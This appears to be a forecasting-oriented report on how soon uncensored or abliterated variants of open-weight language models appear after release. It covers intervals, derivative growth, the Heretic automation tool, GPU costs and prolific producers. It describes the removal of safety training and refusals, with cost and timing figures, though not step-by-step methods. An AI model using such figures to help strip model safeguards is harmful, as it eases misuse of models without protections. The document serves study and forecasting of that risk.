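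The remaining two are Qwen3.6 models with dated variants but no confirmed release date. Featherless' *huihui-ai/Huihui-Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-abliterated* (2026) gives April 18, 2026, for the 35B-A3B variant, and Featherless' *huihui-ai/Huihui-Qwen3.6-27B-abliterated* (2026) gives April 23 for the 27B variant. Calculating the intervals would require the original models' exact release times.

### Medians by size and year

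Several of the intervals are upper limits, so the medians are too. In the next table, Llama 2 appears only under its year because it came in several sizes.

| Group | Usable intervals | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 32 billion parameters | 6 | 2 days at most | About 1 day to 20 months |
| Over 300 billion parameters | 3 | About a week at most | 12 days at most |
| Released in 2023 | 1 | Not meaningful | About 6 months at most |
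| Released in 2024 | 0 | None | None |
| Released in 2025 | 4 | 2 days | 1 day to 20 months |
| Released in 2026 | 5 | About a week at most | About 1 day to 12 days at most |

The median for all ten models is also about a week at most. Medians suit this record better than averages because one extreme case hardly changes them. The six smaller models have a median of two days at most but an average of more than three months, nearly all of it due to OLMo 2 32B. A forecaster who used the average would badly underestimate how fast a popular model gets a variant. The median alone, though, doesn't show that some models go more than a year without one.

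The table is poor evidence that variants of larger models take longer to appear, although it seems to show this. The limits for the three very large models are loose because nobody recorded the upload dates, so all three could have had a variant within two days, like the smaller ones. Size might still matter, and there are practical reasons to expect it to.

The model sizes in the record are also unrepresentative. According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 41% of the repositories linked to uncensored models involve models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Of the ten releases with usable intervals, only Qwen3-8B and the smallest version of Llama 2 are in that range.

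### Have the intervals become shorter?

The dates don't show that popular models get uncensored variants sooner than they used to. Variants of Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b appeared one or two days after release in 2025, and those of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8-27B took about as long in 2026. The higher median for 2026 doesn't show a slowdown either, because three of that year's five releases are the very large models with imprecise dates. The only interval from 2023 and 2024 could be anything up to six months, which is too imprecise to compare with later years.

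This is surprising at first, because making an uncensored model became much easier between those two pairs of releases, when Heretic reduced the work to a single command. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found no models made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's new uncensored models. Output of original uncensored models rose from about 89 a month in the 22 months before Heretic to about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

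For popular models, however, the wait had little room to shrink, because skilled producers were already publishing variants within a day or two of release before Heretic existed. If the tool cut a typical wait from 20 hours to 2, dates that give only the day would barely show it. Weidmann's time of 90 minutes suggests that something like this may have happened, but there is no comparable figure from before the tool.

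A larger change is likely among models that used to be ignored. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* reports that one producer used Heretic to cover 72 model families in 79 days, so that producer must have gone well beyond the most famous releases. The Olmo models fit this explanation. A variant of OLMo 2 32B took about 20 months to appear, while its successor, Olmo 3.1, already had one from someone else by November 2026, at a much younger age. But this is only one pair of models, and Olmo 3.1 may have been more popular.

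Other counts show similar growth in supply. Lin and colleagues found that the number of uncensored models newly created on Hugging Face rose from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025, although their definition also includes repackaged copies and some unmodified models. WXXI News reported about 600 abliterated models on the site in 2024 and more than 6,000 in May 2026. Stokel-Walker reported more than 6,500 in July, using a slightly broader set of labels.

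The number of variants can rise without the first one appearing any sooner. Suppose a model released in 2024 got its first variant after one day and five more within a month, while a model released in 2026 got its first after one day and fifty more within a month. The number of variants would have risen about eightfold, with no change in the time to the first one. The number also rises when developers release more models to alter, or when producers make new variants of older models.

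The claim about popular small models is firmer than the trend, and a simple calculation shows roughly how firm. Five such models in the record had a variant within two days. If the true median for this kind of model were longer than two days, each one would have had less than an even chance of being that fast. The chance of all five managing it would be below

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%.

The calculation assumes that the five cases are independent and weren't picked for their speed, but neither is quite true. The two Qwen3 models came out on the same day, and counting them as one case raises the figure to 1/16, or about 6%. Many of the variants also come from the same people. One account made the earliest known variants of gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B, and the listed variants of Qwen3.5-4B and both Qwen3.6 models. If that account had been inactive for a week in August 2025, the interval for gpt-oss-20b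 might have been longer, although other producers would probably have released variants instead. The bias towards well-publicized cases is harder to correct, because nobody knows how many popular models had slower first variants that went unreported.

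## How do derivatives accumulate after the first ones appear?

Derivatives of a popular open-weight model keep appearing for months after its first uncensored variant, while most models get few or none. Researchers have proposed a formula for this growth, but it is useless for the first days after a release, and its forecast of DeepSeek-R1's downloads was more than 100 times too high. Uncensored variants also spread through compressed copies, which makes them hard to withdraw.

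### The usual order

Repackaged copies usually come first, since they need no training. Some developers make these copies themselves. Tencent released its 299-billion-parameter model Hy3 on July 2, 2026, and published official GGUF copies within eleven days, according to *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026). Outsiders can work at least as fast. Unsloth did so with gpt-oss-20b, and others did with GLM-5.3.

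Fine-tunes and uncensored variants usually appear after the compressed copies, though for a popular small model they may arrive the same day. People can then repackage each of these in turn, as they did with the abliterated Qwen3.8-27B a day after its upload.

Merges tend to come last because their makers need finished models to combine. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, also found them considerably rarer on Hugging Face than other kinds of derivative. The overall order is inferred from how much work each kind takes and from a handful of dated cases, so some releases will not follow it.

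### Family trees

Laufer and colleagues used the source-model tags of 1.86 million models to draw family trees, which link each model to its derivatives, their derivatives and so on. The tree for IBM's language model Granite 3.1 contains 147 models. Five fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies came directly from IBM's original. Only two of these 18, both fine-tunes, had derivatives of their own. The remaining 128 models all descend from those two, so a count of direct derivatives would miss most of the family.

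Quantized copies rarely have derivatives, but Unsloth's are an exception. An August 2026 Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, ranks Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivatives on the site because it publishes versions ready for others to fine-tune. The abliterated gpt-oss-20b is derived from one of these versions.

The trees leave out every derivative whose maker didn't tag a source model. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026), which draws on the same collection, counts about 3.02 million recorded links, but nobody knows how many are missing. In Laufer and colleagues' data, a source model's card is on average about twice as long as its derivative's, so an uncensored variant several steps down the tree may be hard to recognize from its page.

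A total can double depending on what is counted, as it does among four figures for Alibaba's Qwen family. Hugging Face (2026) gave two of them in March. Constellation Research quotes a later one, and Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's own figure in the same month.

| Who counted | When | What the count covers | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | March 2026 | Derivatives | More than 113,000 |
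| Hugging Face | March 2026 | Every model tagged Qwen | More than 200,000 |
| Hugging Face | August 2026 | Derivatives | 151,448 |
| Alibaba | August 2026 | "Derivatives", not defined further | More than 300,000 |

Google's models had 82,506 derivatives by the August count. Qwen's total had been growing by 180 to 210 repositories a day since January, a fairly steady rate that doesn't depend on any one launch. Averaged over the more than 460 models Alibaba has released, that is less than half a derivative per model per day. Individual models may not follow this average, because the family's total can grow steadily even if each release is followed by a burst of derivatives.

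Interest in a single release seems to follow two different patterns. Hugging Face reports that engagement peaks almost at once and lasts about six weeks on average, citing *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025). That paper studied comments and proposed changes on model pages, and only 8.5% of its 1.12 million models had any.

Downloads can keep climbing for much longer. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked Qwen3.5-4B, which Alibaba released in February 2026:

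| Days after release | Total downloads | Average per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 166,000 | 24,000 |
| 14 | 751,000 | 84,000 |
| 30 | 2.4 million | 103,000 |
| 60 | 6.3 million | 130,000 |

Automated systems make some of these downloads, especially for small models. But a model that people have stopped discussing may still be gaining users, and some of them may alter it.

### A growth curve borrowed from citation studies

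Scientific papers have a similar pattern of attention. Most get few citations, a few get thousands, and interest in nearly all of them eventually fades. In 2013 Wang, Song and Barabási published a formula for a paper's citations over time. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, applied it to fine-tunes:

c(t) = m(exp(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

Here c(t) is the total number of fine-tunes t months after the source model's release. The other symbols work as follows:

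- **m** sets the scale. In the citation study it was 30, roughly the number of references in a typical paper. Fine-tuning has no obvious equivalent, so Bhandari and colleagues set it to 1.
- **λ** is the model's "relative fitness", or how attractive it is compared with other models. It fixes the final total, which is exp(λ) − 1 when m is 1.
- **μ** is "immediacy". A larger μ means that the model takes longer to catch on.
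- **σ** is "longevity". A larger σ spreads the growth over a longer time.
- **Φ** is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the number in its brackets is zero.

The formula's logic is easier to see from the rate of growth, which calculus gives as

c′(t) = λ · g(t) · (c(t) + m),

where g(t) is a lognormal curve that rises after the release and then dies away. New fine-tunes arrive faster when a model already has many, because popularity attracts attention, but g(t) shrinks as the model ages and growth eventually stops.

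Take an invented model with λ = 5, μ = 1 and σ = 1. After one month, ln t is 0, so the number in the brackets is −1 and Φ is about 0.159. Multiplying by 5 gives 0.79, exp(0.79) is about 2.2, and subtracting 1 leaves about 1 fine-tune. The same steps give the rest of the curve:

| Months after release | Fine-tunes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2.7 | 11 |
| 6 | 50 |
| 12 | 104 |
| 24 | 137 |
| Ceiling | 147 |

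At 2.7 months Φ has reached one half, but the model has less than a tenth of its eventual fine-tunes because λ and Φ are in the exponent. For the same reason, a small error in estimating λ produces a large error in the forecast. Raising λ from 5 to 6 increases the eventual total from 147 to 402.

### Does the curve work?

The general shape has some support. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest family trees grew along S-shaped curves, and Bhandari and colleagues report that their formula fits most models well. But a curve with three adjustable numbers can fit past data well even if it can't predict future growth.

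The fits are much worse for the models with the most fine-tunes, which matter most. Bhandari and colleagues list their results for the top 50. For ten of these, the fitting failed and returned the same three values each time (λ = 0.5, μ = 2, σ = 0.5), which imply a predicted final total of less than one fine-tune. The failures include Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which were among the newest models in the data. For another ten, λ came out above 30,000. For OpenAI's speech model Whisper-small, λ was about 295,000, so the predicted final total has about 128,000 digits.

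Even some ordinary-looking results can't be right. For Qwen1.5-0.5B, the table lists λ ≈ 21.2, μ ≈ 0 and σ ≈ 3.9. With these values, the formula gives about 6 million fine-tunes after a year, but Hugging Face had only 1.86 million models of all kinds in mid-2025. Either the fit or the published table must be wrong for this model.

The curve has a more basic problem for forecasting the first days, because Bhandari and colleagues counted fine-tunes by month to reduce noise. A model whose first derivative took two hours looks the same in their data as one whose first took three weeks. The invented model above would have 0.04 fine-tunes after a week and 0.00003 after a day. Different values would give higher numbers, but monthly counts provide almost no evidence about which values are right for the first week. The curve also doesn't separate uncensored fine-tunes from the rest.

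The paper made one forecast that can be checked against later data, though it concerns downloads instead of fine-tunes. The forecast, based on 20 days of data, was that DeepSeek-R1 would pass 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days of its release, or by about April 5, 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* put the actual figure at 10.9 million on September 17, more than five months after that date. By May 23, 2026, it had reached 24.8 million, according to Lambert and Brand.

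The forecast was implausible even when compared with downloads across the whole site. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counted 2.2 billion downloads for 851,000 Hugging Face models between June 2020 and August 2025. The paper counted each user at most once per model per day, so its figures are lower than the site's public ones, but the forecast still gave a single model more than half of that total in eleven weeks.

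The predicted shape was wrong as well. The forecast showed growth flattening after several weeks, but R1 averaged about 45,000 downloads a day up to mid-September 2025 and about 56,000 a day over the next eight months. (The two totals come from different sources and may not be fully comparable.) Bhandari and colleagues had warned that the formula fits downloads less well than fine-tunes, and attributed this to missing data from the first days after release. That explanation doesn't apply to R1, because they had been recording downloads daily since September 2024, four months before its release. A forecaster could perhaps use the curve to describe how fine-tunes build up over a year, but should not extend it from a few weeks of early data.

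### A few models get most of the derivatives

In the same study, 52 of 4,121 source models (1.26%) accounted for 80% of all fine-tunes. On average, each of the 52 had about 300 times as many fine-tunes as a model outside the group. The average number of fine-tunes across all source models therefore describes hardly any of them.

Downloads are just as lopsided. Hugging Face found that the 200 most downloaded models, about 0.01% of the total, received 49.6% of downloads, while roughly half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads each.

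The model families that attract the most new derivatives change quickly, so a ranking from 2024 was out of date by 2026. Lambert and Brand measured each developer's share of new derivatives by month. They excluded GGUF and similar copies, as well as anything with five or fewer downloads, so automatic conversions don't explain the pattern. Mistral peaked at 57% in December 2023 and Meta at 44% in August 2024. Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, by which time Meta had fallen to 11%.

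Makers of uncensored variants seem to spread their work across models more widely than other fine-tuners do. In Lambert and Brand's data, Chinese models drew 70% of new derivatives in February 2026. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, their share of new uncensored repositories was 43% to 51% in each quarter after mid-2025. The comparison is rough because the uncensored figures include compressed copies, but it suggests that a model family's total derivatives are an imperfect guide to how much attention it will get from people who remove refusals. Downloads are no better a guide for very large models. DeepSeek-R1 leads its size class in downloads, but Lambert and Brand attribute DeepSeek's influence to heavy use of a few flagship models, not to a broad range of derivatives.

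### Copies that outlast the original

Once an uncensored variant exists, other people compress it. In the census by Garcia and colleagues, original uncensored models had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each. One prolific producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, and without that producer the average falls to 1.9.

Three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies. The largest made 2,905 and runs a partly automated service that has received about 3,000 public requests on its discussion pages. Another made 936 and chose models whose names or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". The third made 364 almost incidentally, among more than 26,000 conversions of all kinds. Because some of these services work from requests, how soon a variant is compressed may depend on when somebody asks for it.

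Repackagers, which convert models into more convenient formats, have become important, and not just for uncensored models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that three of these groups accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025.

Garcia and colleagues argue that this copying makes uncensored models durable. If Hugging Face removes an original, its compressed copies remain under other accounts, and often on sites Hugging Face doesn't control. When the account with 936 copies disappeared, the variants it had compressed did not necessarily disappear too. The mechanism is sound, but Garcia and colleagues don't say how many of those 936 models were still available elsewhere. An obscure variant with a single copy could disappear completely.

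Repackaging is the most concentrated stage of the supply, so action against a few large accounts would affect more copies than action against the same number of producers. It is less clear how long the effect would last, because compressing a model takes little skill and other accounts could probably take over the requests.

Surviving copies can also help date a variant whose original page is gone. If a compressed copy of an uncensored model appeared on June 20, the uncensored model existed by then.

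### From models to applications

Many people will never download a model file but may use a chatbot or tool built on one. The 1,643 public software projects in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* give some idea of how these applications spread. Developers created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025.

This growth doesn't closely track the supply of uncensored models. It sped up in mid-2025, several months before automated tools multiplied the number of new variants in November. Garcia and colleagues link the growth to Ollama, a program that lets users install models from its own library with a single command. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the projects, compared with 14% for direct downloads from Hugging Face.

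The timing rules out the November surge as the original cause, but it doesn't show that Ollama was responsible. AI coding tools also made software easier to write in 2025, which alone could have produced more projects of every kind. The models that developers chose are better evidence of Ollama's role. The Dolphin family of uncensored models powers 499 of the projects, or 30%, which Garcia and colleagues attribute mainly to its place in Ollama's library. Models from the producer whose work led to 1,800 compressed copies power only 109, although those projects are more popular with other developers.

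Applications can also keep using an old model long after newer ones have been uncensored. Two hacking tools from one developer run on a Dolphin version of Mixtral, a model from Mistral's early period of dominance. A further 110 projects mention Telegram, where people can use an uncensored model by messaging a bot, without installing anything or knowing which model it uses.

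## Why do some models get an uncensored version sooner than others?

Popularity probably matters most. A well-known model attracts more people who might uncensor it, so it is more likely that one of them will do it quickly. The model's size, the software that can load it and the habits of a few busy producers also matter. Researchers have measured how some of these factors affect the number of uncensored models, but hardly any have measured how they affect the delay, so much of the evidence is indirect.

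### Automation

Removing a model's refusals took working knowledge of the model's internals until November 2025, when Weidmann released Heretic. The tool made the work much easier because its users don't need to understand the model they are altering. WXXI News quoted the security executive Noam Schwartz as saying that the job used to require a senior data scientist at a leading AI lab, and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. Schwartz has an interest in stressing the threat because his company sells AI security, and a laptop at that price could handle only a small model.

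*Uncensored Open-weight Models* compares production before and after the tool's release. The monthly figures for new producers follow from its totals.

| | 22 months before Heretic | 4.5 months after |
|---|---|---|
| New original uncensored models per month | About 89 | About 338 |
| Total producers by the end | About 640 | 1,055 |
| New producers per month | About 29 | About 92 |

Heretic almost certainly caused part of this rise. Its 132 models made up 55.5% of the output in November 2025. Other methods produced the remaining 106 or so, slightly more than the earlier monthly average for all methods. Heretic's models therefore seem to have added to the usual output instead of replacing it. But that average covers 22 months, so it can hide growth. If other methods had already reached 150 models a month by October, some of November's Heretic users had probably switched from those methods.

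In early 2026 Heretic's share was still 54%. If it stayed near that level throughout, people made about 183 models a month with Heretic and 155 without it. Total output had risen by 249 a month, so Heretic accounts for about three quarters of the rise if none of its users would otherwise have made a model. The remaining 66 a month may be due to developers releasing more models to alter and to demand, which was already growing, since applications built on uncensored models had begun to multiply in mid-2025. Some of the 66 may also be Heretic models that aren't labelled as such, because 21% of all originals don't indicate the technique used and another 17% mention only abliteration.

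Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had made more than 3,500 models with Heretic, according to The Irish Times. The calculation above implies far fewer, about 820 by early March 2026. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because Weidmann's count was later and may include compressed copies.

Heretic may have affected the delay mainly by turning more people into repeat producers. Only 48.7% of its users stopped at one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning. Someone who has done the work before can start as soon as the next model comes out. The extra producers probably made more difference to neglected models than to popular ones, which already had variants within a day or two.

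Before a release, a forecaster can check whether an automated tool works on the model's predecessor and whether anyone still maintains that tool. It is unclear whether anyone will maintain Heretic. Its developer, Weidmann, released version 2.0 in November 2026, then archived the project on November 28 without naming a successor, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ araçlarındaki sansürü kaldıran Heretic'in geliştiricisi evinde ölü bulundu*, a Turkish news report. Police found Weidmann dead the next day. Existing copies should still work, but someone else will have to adapt Heretic to new kinds of model.

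### Size and cost

A large model takes longer to download and needs more expensive hardware to alter. A model's size in gigabytes is its number of parameters in billions times the bits per parameter, divided by 8. An 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits fits on one good consumer graphics card and downloads in about 20 minutes over a 100-megabit home connection. GLM-5.3, at about 1.5 terabytes, would take about 33 hours.

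Even when compressed, the largest models are too big for hobbyists to run. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to KIberblick's German news article *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026). That is just over 2 bits per parameter. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, so running it requires a server with many graphics processors (GPUs), as Digital Trends notes.

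The best cost figures come from Anthropic, which made its own abliterated version of GLM-5.3 to test the model's safeguards. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that this took about 2,200 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour) and cost roughly $4,400. The team had no previous experience with the method, according to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı*. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200.

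How long this takes depends on how many GPUs the team can rent. If the work divides evenly among them, the times are:

| GPUs rented | 2,200 GPU-hours (first attempt) | 600 GPU-hours (experienced team) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.5 days | 3.1 days |
| 32 | 2.9 days | 19 hours |
| 64 | 1.4 days | 9 hours |

An experienced team with one eight-GPU server could therefore finish in about three days, which fits the reports that uncensored versions of GLM-5.3 appeared within days.

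Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* attributes the 2,200 hours to GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, but it probably confuses the two. It says GLM-5.3's weights fill 306 gigabytes at 8 bits each, when 753 billion parameters would fill about 753 gigabytes. If the attribution is right, the full model would probably cost more. The article's rental price is still useful. At $3.79 an hour for each high-end GPU, nearly twice the price Anthropic assumed, the experienced team's bill would be about $2,300.

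A small model costs far less to alter than a large one. If Weidmann's 90 minutes with Gemma 4 used one GPU rented at $2 an hour, the computing cost $3. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a team that used technology available in 2024, before Heretic, to remove most of the safety training from a mid-sized model with 70 billion parameters for under $200.

Larger models don't seem to be harder to uncensor. Sokhansanj found that the modifications worked about equally well at all sizes, and some 14-billion-parameter variants complied as often as 70-billion ones. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a study of 24 open models in which safety training and architecture, but not size, predicted how well abliteration worked. Any delay for larger models is therefore probably due to the cost of modifying them, which fewer people can afford.

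The delay seems to be short. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that several developers had released modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the timing of open-weight releases, reports that the weights followed eleven days later. Counting from that release on July 27 rather than from the announcement, the abliterated version listed by August 2 took at most six days. A few extra days could decide a forecasting question that closes within a week, but would hardly matter to one that closes in three months.

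Models of 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41% of the entries in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. Their cost alone might not explain that share, because developers also release many models of that size. The share is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that producers prefer small models. A fair test would compare the percentage of small releases that get a variant with the percentage of large ones, but nobody has published that comparison.

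Size is one of the easiest causes to check because developers usually announce it before or at release. It also helps to look for smaller models in the same release, such as the six that DeepSeek published alongside R1 or the Flash version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. If a question accepts an uncensored version of any model in the family, it may resolve through the smallest one long before anyone alters the largest.

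### Software support

Producers can't alter a model until their tools can load it. Most tools depend on shared software libraries, which need new code when a developer changes a model's architecture (the way its parts fit together). If Alibaba releases a model with the same architecture as its predecessor, existing tools may work on it within minutes. A new architecture can delay every producer at once, however much experience or money they have.

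A developer can remove this delay by supporting common software for running its model. GLM-5.3's model card listed seven software options, including the widely used Transformers library, noze reported. This support helps people who make uncensored variants as well as ordinary customers.

Number formats can cause a similar delay. OpenAI released gpt-oss in a 4-bit format, and the producer of the first known uncensored gpt-oss-20b worked from Unsloth's 16-bit copy. The producer may have had to wait for that copy or just found it convenient, but any delay was no more than about a day.

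A tool may also load a model but work badly on it. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, refusal rates after standard abliteration ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher in newer models than in their predecessors, given the same search budget. According to the paper, changes in architecture can weaken an edit, but it did not test whether they caused these differences. A producer who gets a poor first result may spend several more days on the model, or upload it anyway with the usual label.

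The evidence that software affects the interval is otherwise anecdotal. No study has recorded when each library began to support each model and compared those dates with the release dates of the first uncensored versions. Before a release, the best sign is whether the developer has said that the architecture is unchanged. Developers also often add support to public libraries a few days before the release, and anyone can see the new code there.

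### Popularity

The first uncensored version of a popular model can reach a larger audience, so more people have a reason to make one. They may want downloads, donations or a reputation, or to use the model themselves. If a model is unpopular, there may be nobody willing to do the work, even if it would be easy.

OLMo 2 32B is the clearest example. It went about 20 months without an abliterated version, but several methods produced one once a researcher tried them, so technical difficulty probably doesn't explain the delay.

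Production is also concentrated in a few families. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* gives the shares separately for Western and Chinese models, but multiplying them out gives approximate shares of the whole:

| Family | Share of uncensored models and compressed copies |
|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen | About 30% |
| Meta's Llama | About 30% |
| Google's Gemma | About 10% |
| Mistral's models | About 9% |

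These four families make up nearly four fifths of the total. Garcia and colleagues think producers choose Qwen mainly because so many people already use it, not because they prefer Chinese models.

Popularity is hard to separate from the other causes. The leading families come in small sizes, run on common software and are familiar to producers. They also contain more models, so they would have more variants even if producers chose at random. OLMo 2 32B avoids some of these problems because its size was ordinary, but it is only one model.

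Forecasters can judge a model's popularity before its release from the previous model in the family. That model's downloads and ordinary derivatives show how many people were interested, but the most useful fact is how soon it got an uncensored version. For a famous developer's first open-weight model, the best available signs are press coverage and discussion among people who run models at home.

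### Licences and access gates

Licences and access gates don't seem to delay uncensored versions of popular models much. A licence might deter people from making them, and a gate might slow people down by requiring them to log in, accept terms or wait for approval before they can download a model.

Llama is the best evidence that restrictions on a model's use and download don't prevent uncensored variants. Meta's licence includes an acceptable-use policy, and Meta gates access to the official Llama repositories, yet Llama is one of the two families with the most uncensored variants. According to KIberblick, GLM-5.3 also had a more restrictive licence than the permissive MIT licence. It still had uncensored variants within days.

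Longpre and colleagues found that licences with acceptable-use policies were replacing fully open ones, measured by share of downloads, but this hasn't stopped the growth in uncensored models. Many people who publish derivatives seem to pay little attention to licences. Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives tend to carry more permissive licences than their source models, which often violates the original terms.

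A gate loses most of its effect once one person gets through. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* notes that copies hosted by third parties don't always require the original's login. If a gate approves requests automatically, the first person can get through in minutes. Manual approval could take days and might delay an uncensored version more, especially for an obscure model with few applicants.

Nobody has compared the delays for gated and ungated models of similar size and popularity, so gating could still have a small effect. The developer's previous releases usually show what kind of licence and gate to expect.

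### Advance notice

When a developer announces a release date in advance, producers can rent hardware, prepare their tools and keep the day free, but they can't alter the model until they have its weights. Advance notice should therefore shorten the time from release to an uncensored version, even though it lengthens the time from announcement.

In 2026 the public had eleven days' notice of Qwen3.8-27B and of Kimi K3, and Z.ai gave two weeks' notice of GLM-5.3's weights, as Axios reported. All three had uncensored variants within about a week of release. This fits the idea that notice helps, but it doesn't seem necessary. An uncensored variant of gpt-oss-20b appeared about a day after release, even though outsiders had no firm date to plan around after OpenAI delayed the model in July 2025.

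Advance notice of a release probably matters more for a very large model, because a producer who needs to rent 32 GPUs could take days to find them. A producer who uses a graphics card at home has little to prepare. There are too few cases to test this, and none of the producers has described how they used the notice.

Announced release dates are easy to find but not always accurate. KIberblick reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights on August 28, after the date it had announced. The dated record gives August 25, so even the date of a past release can be uncertain. For a question with a fixed deadline, a release delay of a few days can matter more than anything producers do afterwards.

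### Prolific producers

A few people make uncensored models so often that altering a new release could be almost routine for them. One account made uncensored versions of models from 72 families in 79 days, or about one family every 26 hours, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. Many of those families were already old, so the figure shows how much one person can do with an automated tool, but not how soon they respond to a new release.

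The dated record provides more direct evidence. A single account made the earliest known variants of both gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that the top 5% of providers received over 60% of the downloads, which gives the leading providers a reason to release variants of each popular model early.

Experience also reduces the work. By Anthropic's estimate for GLM-5.3, it would save a team with one eight-GPU server more than eight days.

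Producers differ in which models they choose to alter. Of three leading producers, one took 61% of its source models from Chinese families, while the other two took 83% and 69% from Western ones. A new model from Qwen, a Chinese family, might therefore interest the first producer more than the other two. Before a release, a forecaster can check which producers altered the previous model in the family, how long they took and whether they have published anything in the past week. The last check is probably the most useful for a short deadline, because a usually fast producer may have stopped publishing.

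Relying on a few people makes the interval less predictable, especially for a model that only one producer would have considered.

### The slowest step

A producer has to download the weights, have software that loads them, find suitable hardware, alter and check the model, and upload the result. The first three can happen at the same time, but the producer can't start editing until all of them are ready. The total time is therefore

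T = max(D, S, H) + E + U,

where D is the time to download the model, S the wait for software, H the time to find hardware, E the editing and checking, and U the upload. "Max" means the longest of the three. With invented but plausible times, in hours:

| Step | Small model | Very large model |
|---|---|---|
| Download (D) | 0.3 | 4 |
| Wait for software (S) | 0 | 48 |
| Find hardware (H) | 0 | 12 |
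| Edit and check (E) | 2 | 75 |
| Upload (U) | 0.5 | 5 |
| **Total (T)** | **2.8** | **128** |

The slowest step largely determines the interval, and speeding up a step that is already quick does little. For the very large model, a faster download would save no time because the producer would still be waiting for software. A tool that cut the editing from 75 hours to 25 would reduce the total to 78 hours, and even instant editing would leave 53. For the small model, every step is so short that the longest delay may be the hours when the producer is asleep.

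The public interval depends on the fastest producer. Suppose each interested person has a 5% chance of finishing within two days, independently of the others. With n such people, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

The chance of a variant within two days is about 14% with three people who might make one and 92% with fifty. A popular model can therefore get a variant sooner even if no individual works any faster. But the calculation doesn't hold when the same obstacle delays everyone. If no software can load the model for three days, the chance of a variant within two days is close to zero, however many people are waiting. A forecaster should therefore look for shared obstacles before counting the people who might want to make a variant.

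### How strong is the evidence for each cause?

The table ranks the causes by how well the evidence links them to how soon an uncensored version appears. A low-ranked cause can still matter a great deal for a particular model.

| Cause | Evidence that it affects the interval | Mostly anecdotal? | What to check before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Moderate: production is concentrated in four families, and an unpopular model waited about 20 months | No, but the slow case is a single model | How soon the previous model got a variant |
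| Prolific producers | Moderate: a few accounts make much of the supply, and one was first at least twice | Partly | Whether they are active and altered the previous model |
| Automation | Strong for the number of variants, weak for the interval | No for the number, yes for the interval | Whether a maintained tool handles the predecessor |
| Size and cost | Good cost figures, but only loose limits on the delay | Partly | Parameter count, number format and smaller versions |
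| Software support | Weak: the mechanism is clear, but nobody has measured the delays | Yes | Whether the architecture is new and libraries support it |
| Advance notice | Weak: three quick cases, and a quick one without a firm date | Yes | The announced date and the developer's record of keeping to it |
| Licences and gates | Weak, and it suggests little effect on popular models | Partly | The licence and whether approval is automatic |

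## How is a base rate estimated from the record?

A base rate is the share of comparable past releases that got an uncensored variant within a stated time. For popular models of up to 32 billion parameters, the record supports a base rate of about 85% within two days, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 95%. The range is wide because only six such releases have usable dates, and the same account made the first known variant for three of them.

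### Choosing comparable releases

The reference class is the set of past releases that a forecaster treats as comparable. A broad class has more cases but mixes unlike models. Suppose 95% of popular models and 30% of obscure ones get a variant within a week. A class with equal numbers of each gives a base rate of 62.5%, which is 32.5 points too low for popular models and 32.5 points too high for obscure ones.

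A narrow class avoids the mixture but contains few cases. Suppose only two earlier models closely resemble the new one, and both got a variant in time. The true share could still be 50%, because at that rate two successes in a row would happen one time in four.

The most useful ways to divide the releases are by size, popularity and period. Splitting each of these in two produces eight classes, which is too many for eleven releases. Ten releases already had usable dates, and the eleventh is Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Willison (2026) noted its release on April 22 in *Qwen3.6-27B*, a post on a software developer's blog. Featherless' *Qwen/Qwen3.6-27B* (2026) gives April 21, perhaps because Alibaba created the repository a day before opening it. Featherless dates the first known variant to April 23, one or two days after the release.

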